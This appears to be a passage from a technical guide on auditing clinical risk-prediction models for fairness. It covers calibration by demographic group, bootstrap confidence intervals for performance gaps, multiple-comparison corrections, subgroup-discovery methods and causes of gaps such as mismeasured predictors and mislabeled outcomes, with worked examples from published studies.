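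Some of the apparent overstatement reflects treatment. Patients who start a statin after their risk assessment have fewer heart attacks, which lowers the observed risk even if the model estimated their untreated risk correctly. Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT* summarises a study of nearly 194,000 adults in which PREVENT understated risk among people who did not receive statins, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations were closer to untreated risk. If doctors prescribe statins more readily to one group, that group's ratio of predicted to observed risk will rise even when the equation estimates untreated risk equally well in every group. An auditor needs to know what risk the model is meant to predict and how many patients in each group began treatment during follow-up.

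### A model with no gap in level

In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model from the records of 6,940 Penn Medicine patients, 59% of them Black. Observed risk divided by predicted risk was 1.00 in both Black and White patients. The C-index was 0.712 in Black patients and 0.689 in White patients. The researchers conclude that the model performs equitably across race and sex.

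The equal ratios are weaker evidence than they appear, because the fitting method all but guarantees them. The model is a logistic regression with an indicator for Black race, and the researchers checked the groups on the same patients they used to fit it. For each yes-or-no predictor $x$, the fitted model satisfies

$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i-p_i)=0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had an event. With $x$ equal to 1 for Black patients, the total predicted risk among them must equal their number of events. The intercept does the same for all patients together, and therefore for everyone who is not Black, most of whom are White. Sex is also among the predictors, so the perfect ratios for men and women follow in the same way.

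The results by drug fit this explanation. The model has an indicator for using only cocaine, and the observed risk in that group was close to the predicted risk. It has no indicator for using both cocaine and methamphetamine, and the observed risk among people who used both was 1.21 times the predicted risk, though with only 261 patients the difference could be due to chance.

Predicted and observed risks also differed within the groups, even though the ratios were equal. The integrated calibration index was 0.015 in Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 in White, female and male patients. Small samples tend to raise this index, but Black patients were the larger racial group, so sample size doesn't explain the difference.

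The sample is also a problem because Harris and colleagues kept only patients who had an event within three years or came back to the health system after that. This excludes patients who left early without an event, which overstates risk most in the group that leaves soonest. The observed three-year risk of 29.6% is therefore probably too high, and if Black and White patients left at different rates, a model that matches the observed risk in both groups could still be wrong by different amounts. Testing the model on new patients, with censoring weights to account for those who leave, would show whether its predictions match observed risk equally well in both groups.

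## Bootstrapped confidence intervals for a performance gap

If an auditor tested the same model on a new sample of patients from the same hospital, the measured gap between two groups would differ. With a small group, it could double or change sign. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. Simple formulas can calculate this interval for some measures, such as the AUC, but not for every weighted measure of censored outcomes. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, works for nearly all of them. It treats the test dataset as if it were the whole population and draws many new samples from it to see how much the gap varies.

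### The algorithm

1. Draw patients at random from the test dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear two or three times and about 37% do not appear at all. Each patient keeps the same follow-up time, event indicator, group label and predicted risk.
2. Estimate the censoring weights again from the new sample, separately for each group if the original analysis did so.
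3. Calculate the performance measure for both groups and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat these steps 1,000 times or more.
5. Sort the resulting gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

The unit resampled in step 1 has to be the patient. Hospital data often have several rows per patient, and a patient whose outcome is hard to predict on one visit is probably hard to predict on the next. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of events in intensive care on 8,995 stays by 5,794 patients. If all of a patient's stays gave the same result, the correct interval would be at least 25% wider than one that treated the stays as independent.

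Resampling pairs is a much worse mistake. A test set with 100 patients who had the event and 900 who did not contains 90,000 pairs, but each patient with an event appears in 900 of them. If the C-index is 0.75, treating the pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.003. The usual formula for the AUC, which accounts for the shared patients, gives 0.057, about 20 times as much.

The analyst can resample patients within each group, which keeps the group sizes fixed, or from the whole cohort, which lets the sizes vary. With 30 minority patients among 1,000, the number in a resample would usually be between 20 and 40. Letting the sizes vary suits a study that enrolled whoever came in, while fixing them suits one that recruited a set number from each group. The two intervals are usually similar, but fixed sizes are safer for a very small group because every resample then includes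 patients from it. Fixing the number of events as well would be wrong for calibration, since much of the uncertainty about a group's observed risk comes from how many events it happened to have.

Group B of the eight-patient cohort shows why step 2 is necessary. Its estimated ten-year risk is 0.625, with B3's event counted as 1.5 because B2 left at year four. Suppose a resample contains B1, B3 and two copies of B2. Two of the three patients under observation at year four now leave, so B3's event counts as 3 and the estimated risk is $(1+3)/4=1$. If a resample instead contains B1, B3 and two copies of B4, nobody leaves early and the estimated risk is $2/4=0.50$. An analyst who kept the original weight of 1.5 would get 0.625 both times and miss this source of variation.

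### Percentile, normal and bias-corrected intervals

Step 5 describes the percentile interval. There are two common alternatives.

| Interval | How to find its ends | Sensible number of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | observed gap ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the resampled gaps | 200 or more |
| Percentile | 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled gaps | 1,000 or more |
| Bias-corrected | percentiles shifted to allow for resampled gaps that run high or low | 3,000 or more |

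The normal interval needs the fewest resamples because all of them help estimate one standard deviation. But it is always symmetric, so it fits poorly when a C-index is close to 1 or a group has few events. The percentile interval can be asymmetric, but its ends depend on the few most extreme gaps. With 1,000 resamples, 25 gaps lie beyond each end, and with 100, only two or three do. If the resampled gaps are roughly normal, each end of a percentile interval is typically off by 8% of the gap's standard error with 1,000 resamples and 27% with 100, compared with 14% for a normal interval with 100.

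The bias-corrected interval starts from the share of resampled gaps that fall below the observed gap, $p_0$, which should be about half. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $z_0=\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$, its ends are at the percentiles

$$\Phi(2z_0-1.96)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(2z_0+1.96)$$

If 58% of the resampled gaps are below the observed gap, $z_0$ is 0.20 and the ends of the interval move to the 6th and 99.1st percentiles. Only nine of 1,000 resampled gaps lie above the upper end, so the analyst needs about twice as many resamples to estimate that percentile as precisely as the 97.5th. Because $p_0$ is also estimated from the resamples, the analyst needs still more. The BCa version also corrects for a standard error that changes with the size of the gap.

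Extra resamples only reduce the error from the simulation. They add no information about the patients.

### Uncertainty the interval leaves out

In all three versions, the interval describes how the gap would vary if someone tested the same model on other samples from the same population. If the developers had trained the model on different patients, its predictions would have changed, probably most for groups with little training data. An analyst can include this variation by resampling the training data and refitting the model each time, which takes little computation for a Cox model but is rarely practical for a large neural network. A hospital that has already bought a model needs the interval for that fixed model, while a researcher who says that a training method treats groups unequally needs the interval that includes refitting.

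Resampling also copies any errors in the demographic labels. If a fifth of the people recorded as belonging to a minority really belong to the majority, the same fraction will be mislabeled, on average, across the resamples. More data with the same error rate would narrow the interval without correcting the estimated gap.

The interval also doesn't account for how performance might change at another hospital. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, built models for lung cancer patients on immunotherapy. For two-year survival, the model that used clinical and blood data had an AUC of 0.74 (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.81) in test patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. At the University of Chicago, which supplied none, the AUC was 0.60, well below that interval. The interval comes from DeLong's formula,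 but a bootstrap of the same test patients would have had the same limitation.

### Comparing two groups, a group with everyone, or two models

When the comparison is between two separate groups, no patient is in both, so their errors are independent and the squared standard errors add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_a^2+\mathrm{SE}_b^2}$$

The smaller group usually accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the gap. If the standard error is 0.03 for the smaller group and 0.005 for the majority, the standard error of the gap is 0.0304, and a majority sample of unlimited size would only reduce that to 0.03.

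Comparing a group with the whole population, which includes that group, makes the gap smaller. As before, if the measure averages over patients, the gap is $1-p$ times as large as the gap between the group and everyone else, where $p$ is the group's share of patients. A gap of 0.10 between the groups becomes 0.079 if the minority is 21% of patients and 0.055 if it is 45%. With fixed group sizes, the correct interval shrinks by the same factor, so the gap looks smaller but is no more or less certain. The analyst has to calculate the group's and the population's performance from the same resample. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, treating the two figures as independent would multiply the interval's width by $\sqrt{(1+p)/(1-p)}$, making it 24% too wide for a minority of 21% and 62% too wide for one of 45%.

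The factor of $1-p$ does not apply to the C-index, because the overall index also includes pairs of patients from different groups. In the simulated population used earlier to discuss asymmetry, the correct model had a concordance of 0.75 within both groups and 0.83 across them, so each group had a lower concordance than the whole population.

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared subgroups with the full test set for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The AUC was 0.89 both overall and for White patients, whose result could hardly differ from the total because they made up 71% of the data. The paper then compared pairs of groups directly with a bootstrap test. The model did significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, whose AUC was 0.86. The gap between White and Hispanic patients was more than twice as large, with a Hispanic AUC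 of 0.97, but it was not significant. Black patients made up 9% of the data and Hispanic patients 3%.

When a new model is compared with an old one for a particular group, both models make predictions for the same patients. A resample that happens to contain easily ranked patients raises both C-indexes, so subtracting one from the other within each resample cancels much of this shared variation. If the two C-indexes have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.63 times that of either one. Resampling separately for each model would raise this to 1.41 times and make the confidence interval more than twice as wide as it should be.

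Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *MOTOR*, used paired resampling for a large model that they pretrained on health records and then adapted to predict six diagnoses, including stroke and pancreatic cancer. They resampled the test patients 1,000 times and compared the model with a survival forest in each demographic group, using a time-dependent version of the C-index averaged over the diagnoses:

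| Group | MOTOR | Survival forest | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.850 | 0.788 | 6.2 (5.4 to 7.0) |
| Asian | 0.853 | 0.793 | 5.9 (3.9 to 8.1) |
| African American | 0.834 | 0.761 | 7.3 (0.6 to 13.2) |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.914 | 0.841 | 7.3 (−4.4 to 15.4) |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.787 | 0.810 | −2.2 (−20.9 to 17.1) |

African American and Pacific Islander patients had the same estimated improvement, but only the African American interval excludes zero. For American Indian patients, the interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 17. Steinberg and colleagues conclude that MOTOR does not reduce performance in sensitive groups, "with one statistically insignificant exception". This is too reassuring, because the interval is too wide to rule out a serious loss. In the model card, they more cautiously describe their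 ability to validate the model for American Indian and Native Hawaiian patients as poor.

The sample sizes explain the width of the confidence interval. The dataset had 2,163 cases of pancreatic cancer. American Indian patients made up 0.3% of the dataset, and 15% of all patients were in the test set. If pancreatic cancer was as common in this group as in others, the test set would contain about one American Indian patient with the disease.

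The table also does not show whether MOTOR narrowed the gap. The estimated gap between White and African American patients fell by 1.1 points, from 2.7 with the survival forest to 1.6 with MOTOR. Combining the two groups' intervals gives a range of about −6 to +7 points for this reduction, so the gap may have grown.

### Checking published intervals

Because separate groups are independent, a reader can check a published gap using only the two groups' own intervals. In the Kaiser study of PREVENT, Au and colleagues report a C-index of 0.764 (0.761 to 0.767) for White members and 0.757 (0.733 to 0.780) for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander members. The margins are about 0.003 and 0.0235, so the margin for the difference is

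$$\sqrt{0.003^2+0.0235^2}\approx 0.024$$

The difference of −0.007 should then have an interval of about −0.031 to 0.017. The published one is −0.032 to 0.015, which is close enough. The same check fails for some of the Asian ethnic groups:

| Group | Difference from White | Interval from the two groups' own figures | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, all | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.017 | 0.001 to 0.016 |
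| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | −0.007 | −0.031 to 0.017 | −0.032 to 0.015 |
| Chinese | 0.042 | 0.022 to 0.062 | 0.022 to 0.057 |
| Filipino | −0.004 | −0.018 to 0.010 | −0.016 to 0.009 |
| Korean | −0.016 | −0.051 to 0.019 | −0.094 to 0.086 |
| South Asian | −0.003 | −0.033 to 0.027 | −0.054 to 0.005 |
| Vietnamese | −0.026 | −0.063 to 0.011 | −0.039 to 0.019 |

The interval for the Korean gap is 2.6 times too wide. The South Asian interval has the right width but is about two points too low. The Vietnamese interval is narrower than the interval for the Vietnamese C-index alone, but it should be at least as wide, because a difference between independent groups is at least as uncertain as the estimate for either group.

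The errors in the Korean interval are too large to be explained by Au and colleagues' use of 100 resamples, which should typically put the ends of the interval off by about 0.005. They are off by 0.043 and 0.067. The number of events also suggests that the intervals for the differences are wrong. The usual AUC formula gives a margin of nine points for about 40 events, but the published event rate implies that Korean members had more than 100. The published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

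One hundred resamples are enough for the Pacific Islander result, because no plausible error in the ends of the interval would change the conclusion that the gap could favor either group. They are too few for the result on all Asian members. The lower end of that interval is only 0.001 above zero, and its typical simulation error is also about 0.001, so a rerun with different random numbers could make the difference "not significant". Several thousand resamples would settle this and would take some more computing time. A difference of 0.009 would matter little to patients whether or not it is significant.

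### What overlapping intervals mean

Overlapping intervals don't show that a model works equally well in two groups, though readers often take them that way. At Kaiser, the interval for White members lies entirely inside the one for Pacific Islander members, yet the model's C-index could be three points lower for Pacific Islander members. To show that performance in two groups is close enough, an auditor has to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval for the gap lies within it. With a margin of two points, the Pacific Islander result fails this test because the interval for the gap extends to −0.032. The study had too few Pacific Islander events to rule out a gap, but this result doesn't show that there is one.

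The opposite rule, which counts a gap as real only if the two intervals do not overlap, is too strict. Suppose the C-index is 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) in one group and 0.75 (0.72 to 0.78) in another. The intervals overlap between 0.77 and 0.78, but the gap is 0.05 with a margin of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}=0.042$, so its interval, 0.008 to 0.092, excludes zero. When two groups have equal standard errors, requiring non-overlap cuts the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 0.6%, so the auditor misses many real gaps.

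The rule requires too large a gap, and the excess depends on the comparison. It is 41% for two groups with equal standard errors, but only 12% for Pacific Islander and White members at Kaiser, because the White interval is so narrow. For two models tested on the same patients, with the correlation of 0.8 used above, the rule requires a difference about three times as large as it should be.

### Why the number of events matters

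A C-index is less precise in a group of 10,000 patients with 100 events than in a group of 1,000 with 200 events. At a C-index of 0.75, the margins of error are 0.056 and 0.042, respectively. When events are rare, the group already has many patients without the event, so adding more of them does little to improve precision. The same is true of the observed risk in a calibration ratio, whose relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events.

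| Events in the group | Margin for a C-index of 0.75 | Margin for observed risk | Patients needed if 2% have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.18 | ±62% | 500 |
| 25 | ±0.11 | ±39% | 1,250 |
| 50 | ±0.08 | ±28% | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±0.06 | ±20% | 5,000 |
| 250 | ±0.04 | ±12% | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | ±0.02 | ±6% | 50,000 |

These are approximations for patients with complete follow-up. Variable censoring weights make the margins wider.

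Pacific Islander members at Kaiser had 416 events, for which the rule gives a C-index margin of 0.027. The bootstrap gave about 0.024.

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to plan a study. If the majority group is very large, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in the C-index requires a standard error of at most $0.05/2.8=0.018$, or about 250 minority events. At an event rate of 2%, that is 12,500 minority patients. If the minority is 3% of the population, a study that enrols everyone needs more than 400,000 patients. Enrolling only minority patients once the majority result is precise would require far fewer patients. Longer follow-up also helps, because it adds events without adding patients.

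### When the bootstrap breaks down

The bootstrap resamples only patients already in the data. In group A of the eight-patient cohort, the model ranked all five comparable pairs correctly, so every resample in which the C-index can be calculated gives exactly 1. The 95% interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, even though group A's four patients are too few to show that the model ranks perfectly.

In group B, the model ranked three of four pairs correctly. Drawing four patients with replacement gives 256 equally likely sequences, few enough to check them all. The index is undefined in the 32 sequences that contain no comparable pair. Among the other 224, it is 0 in 14 and 1 in 114, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. The other group has the same number of patients and events, but its interval has zero width.

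When events are rare, about $e^{-k}$ of the resamples from a dataset with $k$ events contain none, which is 37% for one event, 5% for three and less than 1% for five. Some software drops these resamples without a warning, so the interval describes only the resamples that contain events. If a program records them as zero instead, the interval becomes meaningless.

That second error probably occurred in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which tested two models that detect a narrowed heart valve from ultrasound scans. This is a yes-or-no diagnosis without follow-up. Each of the three test sets had at least 100 scans from White patients but only three to eight from each of the Black, Asian and Latino groups. The AUC intervals for all three minority groups ran from 0.00 to 1.00 for both models.

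For Black patients, one model, PanEcho, had an AUC of 1.00 in all three test sets. A perfect ranking stays perfect in every resample that contains patients both with and without the outcome, so the interval should have been 1.00 to 1.00. The reported average over the resamples was 0.82, which is about the share of resamples that would contain both kinds of patient. This suggests that resamples with only one kind were counted as zero. Either interval would be useless as a measure of precision, and Feeney and colleagues rightly conclude that there is too little data to show that the models work in these groups.

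With so few events, an auditor can report the counts and leave out the interval, or pool several years or hospitals. A statistical model that uses data from other groups also gives narrower intervals, but it pulls the minority's result towards everyone else's. This partly assumes that the survival model performs similarly across groups, which is what the audit is meant to test.

### Correcting for many groups

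Each comparison in an audit adds a chance of a false alarm. If an audit makes ten independent comparisons and no gap is real, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. Comparing eight groups pairwise takes 28 comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each 95% interval becomes a 99.5% interval and is 43% wider, so the group needs about twice as many events to restore the original width. The analyst also needs around 10,000 resamples, since only two or three of 1,000 would fall beyond each end of the interval. The Kaiser results include C-index differences from White members for nine groups. The published intervals exclude zero for two of them, Chinese members and all Asian members. After a Bonferroni correction using standard errors from the groups' own intervals, only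 the interval for Chinese members still excludes zero.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and reports the gaps for that p-value and all those before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst reports three gaps instead of the one reported under Bonferroni.

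Any correction for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, and gaps in small groups are already hard to detect. If missing a harmful gap is worse than investigating a false alarm, an auditor may prefer to publish uncorrected intervals for every group, along with the number of comparisons. But a claim that the model performs badly for one particular group needs the correction, especially if the auditor chose that group after seeing the results.

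### Searching for badly served groups

Some methods search the data for groups in which a model does badly, without a predefined list of groups. They can find combinations that nobody thought to check, such as older women with low blood pressure. They also tend to pick groups whose estimates are low by chance. If a model works equally well in 20 groups and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will on average be 0.056 below the true value.

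*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) addresses this with an "unfairness tree". For each characteristic, such as age, the algorithm sorts patients by it and compares the running share of all events with the running share of all predicted risk. Where the two diverge, the model understates risk for some patients relative to others. The algorithm then shuffles the patients' outcomes 500 times, keeping each outcome paired with its prediction, to see how large a divergence chance alone produces. It splits the data on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of divergence, after a Bonferroni correction, and repeats the process in each part.

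In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When the differences were large, it split in 94% of runs. However, because both totals are shares, a model that halves everyone's risk would pass the test.

Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 trial patients. All six had similar overall AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82. Using the tree, they found that one model substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had longer times to treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease. They fitted the models on 20% of the patients, searched for groups in 60% and measured the gaps again in the remaining 20%. The two sets of gap estimates correlated strongly, most reliably after the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 patients. They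 still describe the group estimates from the search as exploratory, because an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the algorithm having chosen the group for its gap. The method also needs a known yes-or-no outcome, so applying it to a survival model would require adding censoring weights and testing the false-alarm rate again.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched chest X-rays for groups in which a model failed to recognise an enlarged heart. Their method clustered the images into 15 groups, and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across them. Across groups based on recorded information, including race, sex and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. They conclude that the search reveals larger disparities than the usual audit.

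Part of that difference arises because the clustering used the model's own predictions. In the worst group, the model identified 98% of enlarged hearts but only 2% of normal ones, so it called nearly every image positive. Accuracy in such a group is close to the share of patients who have the condition, which works out to 61%. Patients who all receive a high predicted risk are also harder to rank, as the earlier examples of case mix showed, which lowers the group's AUC, here 0.67. Demographic groups are not selected using the model's predictions, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

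Some of the discovered groups also had no clear description, so a clinic couldn't warn doctors about them. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model found. To confirm such a finding, an auditor would have to define the cluster by a rule that does not depend on the model's predictions, apply the rule to new patients, and bootstrap the gap in that sample.

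## Why a model can perform worse for a minority

A confidence interval can show that a gap is probably real, but not what caused it. Differences in case mix or censoring can produce a gap by themselves, and Jeanselme and colleagues showed that treating deaths from other causes as censoring can too. The other main possible causes are few training patients from the minority, poorly recorded predictors, a predictor whose effect differs between groups, a different baseline hazard, and a recorded outcome that differs from the true one.

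*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for yes-or-no outcomes that can distinguish case mix from most of these other causes. The auditor checks whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome among patients with the same recorded predictors. If it doesn't, one model can be the best possible for every group, and that model's performance differs across groups only because their predictors are distributed differently. If it does, any of the candidate causes except having few training patients could be responsible, and the test can't show which.

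### The pattern each cause leaves

The table uses an invented model with one normally distributed predictor, where each standard deviation increase multiplies the hazard by 2.7. The model is correct in the majority, events are rare and nobody leaves follow-up early. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the minority. The slope is the log-odds version, and the last two columns show mean predicted risk divided by recorded risk and by true risk.

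| What differs in the minority | AUC | Slope | Predicted to recorded | Predicted to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictor measured with error | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Predictor has two-thirds of the effect | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Baseline hazard 50% higher | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Baseline hazard a third lower | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
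| A third of events unrecorded | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The measurement error here has half the variance of the predictor. An auditor can calculate every column except the last. Without that column, the auditor cannot distinguish unrecorded events from a lower baseline hazard.

### Few training patients

Fitting a model means choosing the weights that give the smallest total error. If 5% of the training patients belong to the minority, fitting them badly adds little to that total. This does harm only if the minority differs from the majority. For example, if a predictor's effect in the minority is two-thirds of its effect in the majority, the weight fitted to all patients together will be about 98% of the majority's, and adding more majority patients will only bring it closer to 100%. If the effects and the baseline hazard are the same in both groups, a Cox model trained on the majority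 alone will also work in the minority.

A developer can fit a separate model for the minority, but with few events, that model is more likely to give weight to characteristics that differed only by chance between patients with and without the event. These weights act like measurement error in the predicted risk. If they add half as much variance as the real predictor, the AUC is again 0.72 and the slope 0.67. The average prediction stays about right because the model was fitted to the group's own event rate.

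To test for this cause, the developer can refit the model with increasing numbers of minority patients and plot the minority's C-index on the same test set each time. If the C-index is still rising at the end of the curve, more patients would help, but if it has levelled off, the poor performance has another cause.

### Predictors with errors or missing values

Random error spreads out the measured values but not the true risks. A patient with a very high reading is therefore less ill, on average, than the reading suggests, so the model's high predictions are too high. The model also ranks patients by risk less accurately.

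Missing values can instead lower the average prediction. If half the minority's values are missing at random and the hospital fills them in with the average, the AUC in the invented model falls to 0.65 and the predicted-to-observed ratio falls to 0.80. The ratio falls because a few patients at very high risk pull the average risk up, so a patient with an average reading has a below-average risk. This may be one reason PREVENT understated risk more at Duke when Hong and colleagues added patients whose missing values they had replaced with medians.

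An auditor can start by comparing how often values are missing in each group and how well the model works in patients with complete records. Detecting measurement error requires measuring a sample of patients again with a better instrument or comparing repeated readings taken close together.

### A different effect or baseline hazard

A predictor with a weaker effect in the minority gives the same slope as a predictor measured with error. An interaction term, which lets a predictor's weight differ by group, will not distinguish the two, because measurement error also shrinks the fitted weight. If the effect is still weaker when the predictor is measured more accurately, the difference is probably real.

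One model may then be unable to fit both groups. *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the performance gap between them. The limit has two parts. The first is the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve in the two groups, and the second depends on how much the groups' data distributions differ. Developers can reduce the second part by training a model to use features that look alike in both groups, but this doesn't reduce the first if the same features imply different risks in each group.

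A different baseline hazard is easier to recognise, because the model ranks patients well within the group but gets the level of risk wrong. Gauen and colleagues found that PREVENT ranked Black adults in their thirties well but underestimated their risk, which fits this pattern. An analyst can test this explanation by multiplying the group's baseline hazard by one constant and checking in new patients whether predicted and observed risk then match along the whole calibration curve. Even if they do, the constant describes the difference without explaining it, because it combines the effects of every cause of the disease that the model leaves out.

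### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Suppose doctors miss a third of the minority's events. The model in the table predicts the true risk correctly, but an auditor who compares its predictions with the records finds a ratio of predicted to recorded events of 1.50 and concludes that the model overstates risk. If the developer then cuts the group's predictions by a third, the ratio becomes 1.00, but the predictions will be a third below the true risk. A model trained on the same records with race as a predictor could underestimate the group's risk in the same way, even if no one adjusted its predictions.

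Late diagnosis has a similar effect. If the true hazard is 2% a year, the ten-year risk is 18.1%. If doctors diagnose everyone in one group two years late, the recorded ten-year risk is 14.8%.

This is the hardest cause to find because every measure of performance uses the recorded outcome as the truth. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that in medical imaging, even a model that made no errors on its biased training data would reproduce the bias. Pfohl and colleagues add that nobody can detect such bias from the observed data without knowing how it arose.

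The best-known example is a model that predicts cost rather than time to an event. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted the next year's medical costs from insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically.

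The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients had costs of \$5,147 the following year and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found that the program slightly understated them for Black patients.

The model was badly wrong about patients' health. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' care cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients' care for the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those who qualified from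 17.7% to 46.5%.

The number of conditions is also an imperfect standard, because a doctor has to diagnose each one. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also used test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement but exist only for patients who had the tests. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

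The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

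For a survival model, the equivalent check is to use an outcome whose recording depends less on access to care, such as death. For a disease, researchers can test a random sample from each group, whether or not the patients have symptoms, and count the cases missing from the records.

### Experiments that damage the data on purpose

In real records, several causes usually act together, and nobody knows the size of each. Sonabend and colleagues damaged 29 published survival datasets to see which measures would change. They split each dataset at random into halves, left one half alone and damaged a share of the other. They did this either by shuffling the predictors among the chosen patients, so that each had someone else's characteristics, or by deleting those patients. They then trained a separate survival forest on each half and calculated the absolute gap between the halves on eight measures,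 repeating this as the damaged share rose from 0% to 90%.

The slopes below give the increase in the gap as the damaged share goes from none to all:

| Measure | Predictors shuffled | Patients deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C-index | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Uno's C-index | 0.124 | 0.078 |
| Weighted Brier score | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Weighted log loss | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Observed events ÷ predicted events | 0.011 | 0.197 |
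| Right-censored log-likelihood | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.088 |
| Weighted log-likelihood | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.083 |
| D-calibration | 0.487 (not significant) | 0.646 (not significant) |

The D-calibration slopes are larger only because that statistic has a different scale. Shuffling barely affected the ratio of observed to predicted events, because it leaves the number of events in the group unchanged. Sonabend and colleagues still count the ratio as detecting the damage, with a slope of 0.011, although they call the log-likelihood's slope of 0.009 too small to be meaningful. They conclude that ranking measures capture bias best but miss calibration errors.

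Deleting patients gave weaker evidence of harm than the slopes suggest. The average C-index gap was 0.032 with nobody deleted, 0.040 with half the patients deleted and 0.116 with 90% deleted. The first gap is due to chance, because the patients were split into halves at random. Deleting patients also shrinks the test data, which makes chance gaps larger. If chance error grows as it usually does with smaller samples, it would raise the gap to about 0.039 with half deleted and 0.075 with 90% deleted. The experiment therefore shows almost no harm from losing half the patients, and over half of the rise at 90% could be due to chance. The smallest dataset had 167 patients, so deleting 90% of one half left about eight patients in that half.

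The design also differs from clinical practice. Each half had its own model, whereas a clinic usually applies one model to everyone, and the "groups" had no real differences in effects or baseline hazard. Neither method changed the outcomes, so the experiment could not test which measures would detect a wrong label.

Pham and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from chest X-rays, after corrupting the outcomes or images in the training data for one sex. Adding noise to the event times mainly worsened the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over time. Swapping event and censoring labels mainly worsened the C-index and AUC, and adding noise to the images worsened all the measures. The effects of the label errors were visible because the test data did not contain those errors. In a real audit, the test records usually come from the same clinics as the training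 records and have the same errors.

Sometimes the corruption reduced the model's performance for the other sex as much or more, and the gap shrank. An auditor who reports only the gap would call this an improvement, so audits also need to report each group's performance.

The researchers also measured how much groups differed in their images, event times, censoring rates, and the links between images and outcomes. In a dataset of eye photographs, the C-index gap was 11.1 points by race, 2.2 by age and 1.3 by sex. Racial groups also differed more than age or sex groups in censoring rates and in how closely images were linked to outcomes. But the study covers only eight combinations of dataset and demographic attribute, so this is weak evidence about which difference caused the gap.

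### The same scores in three datasets

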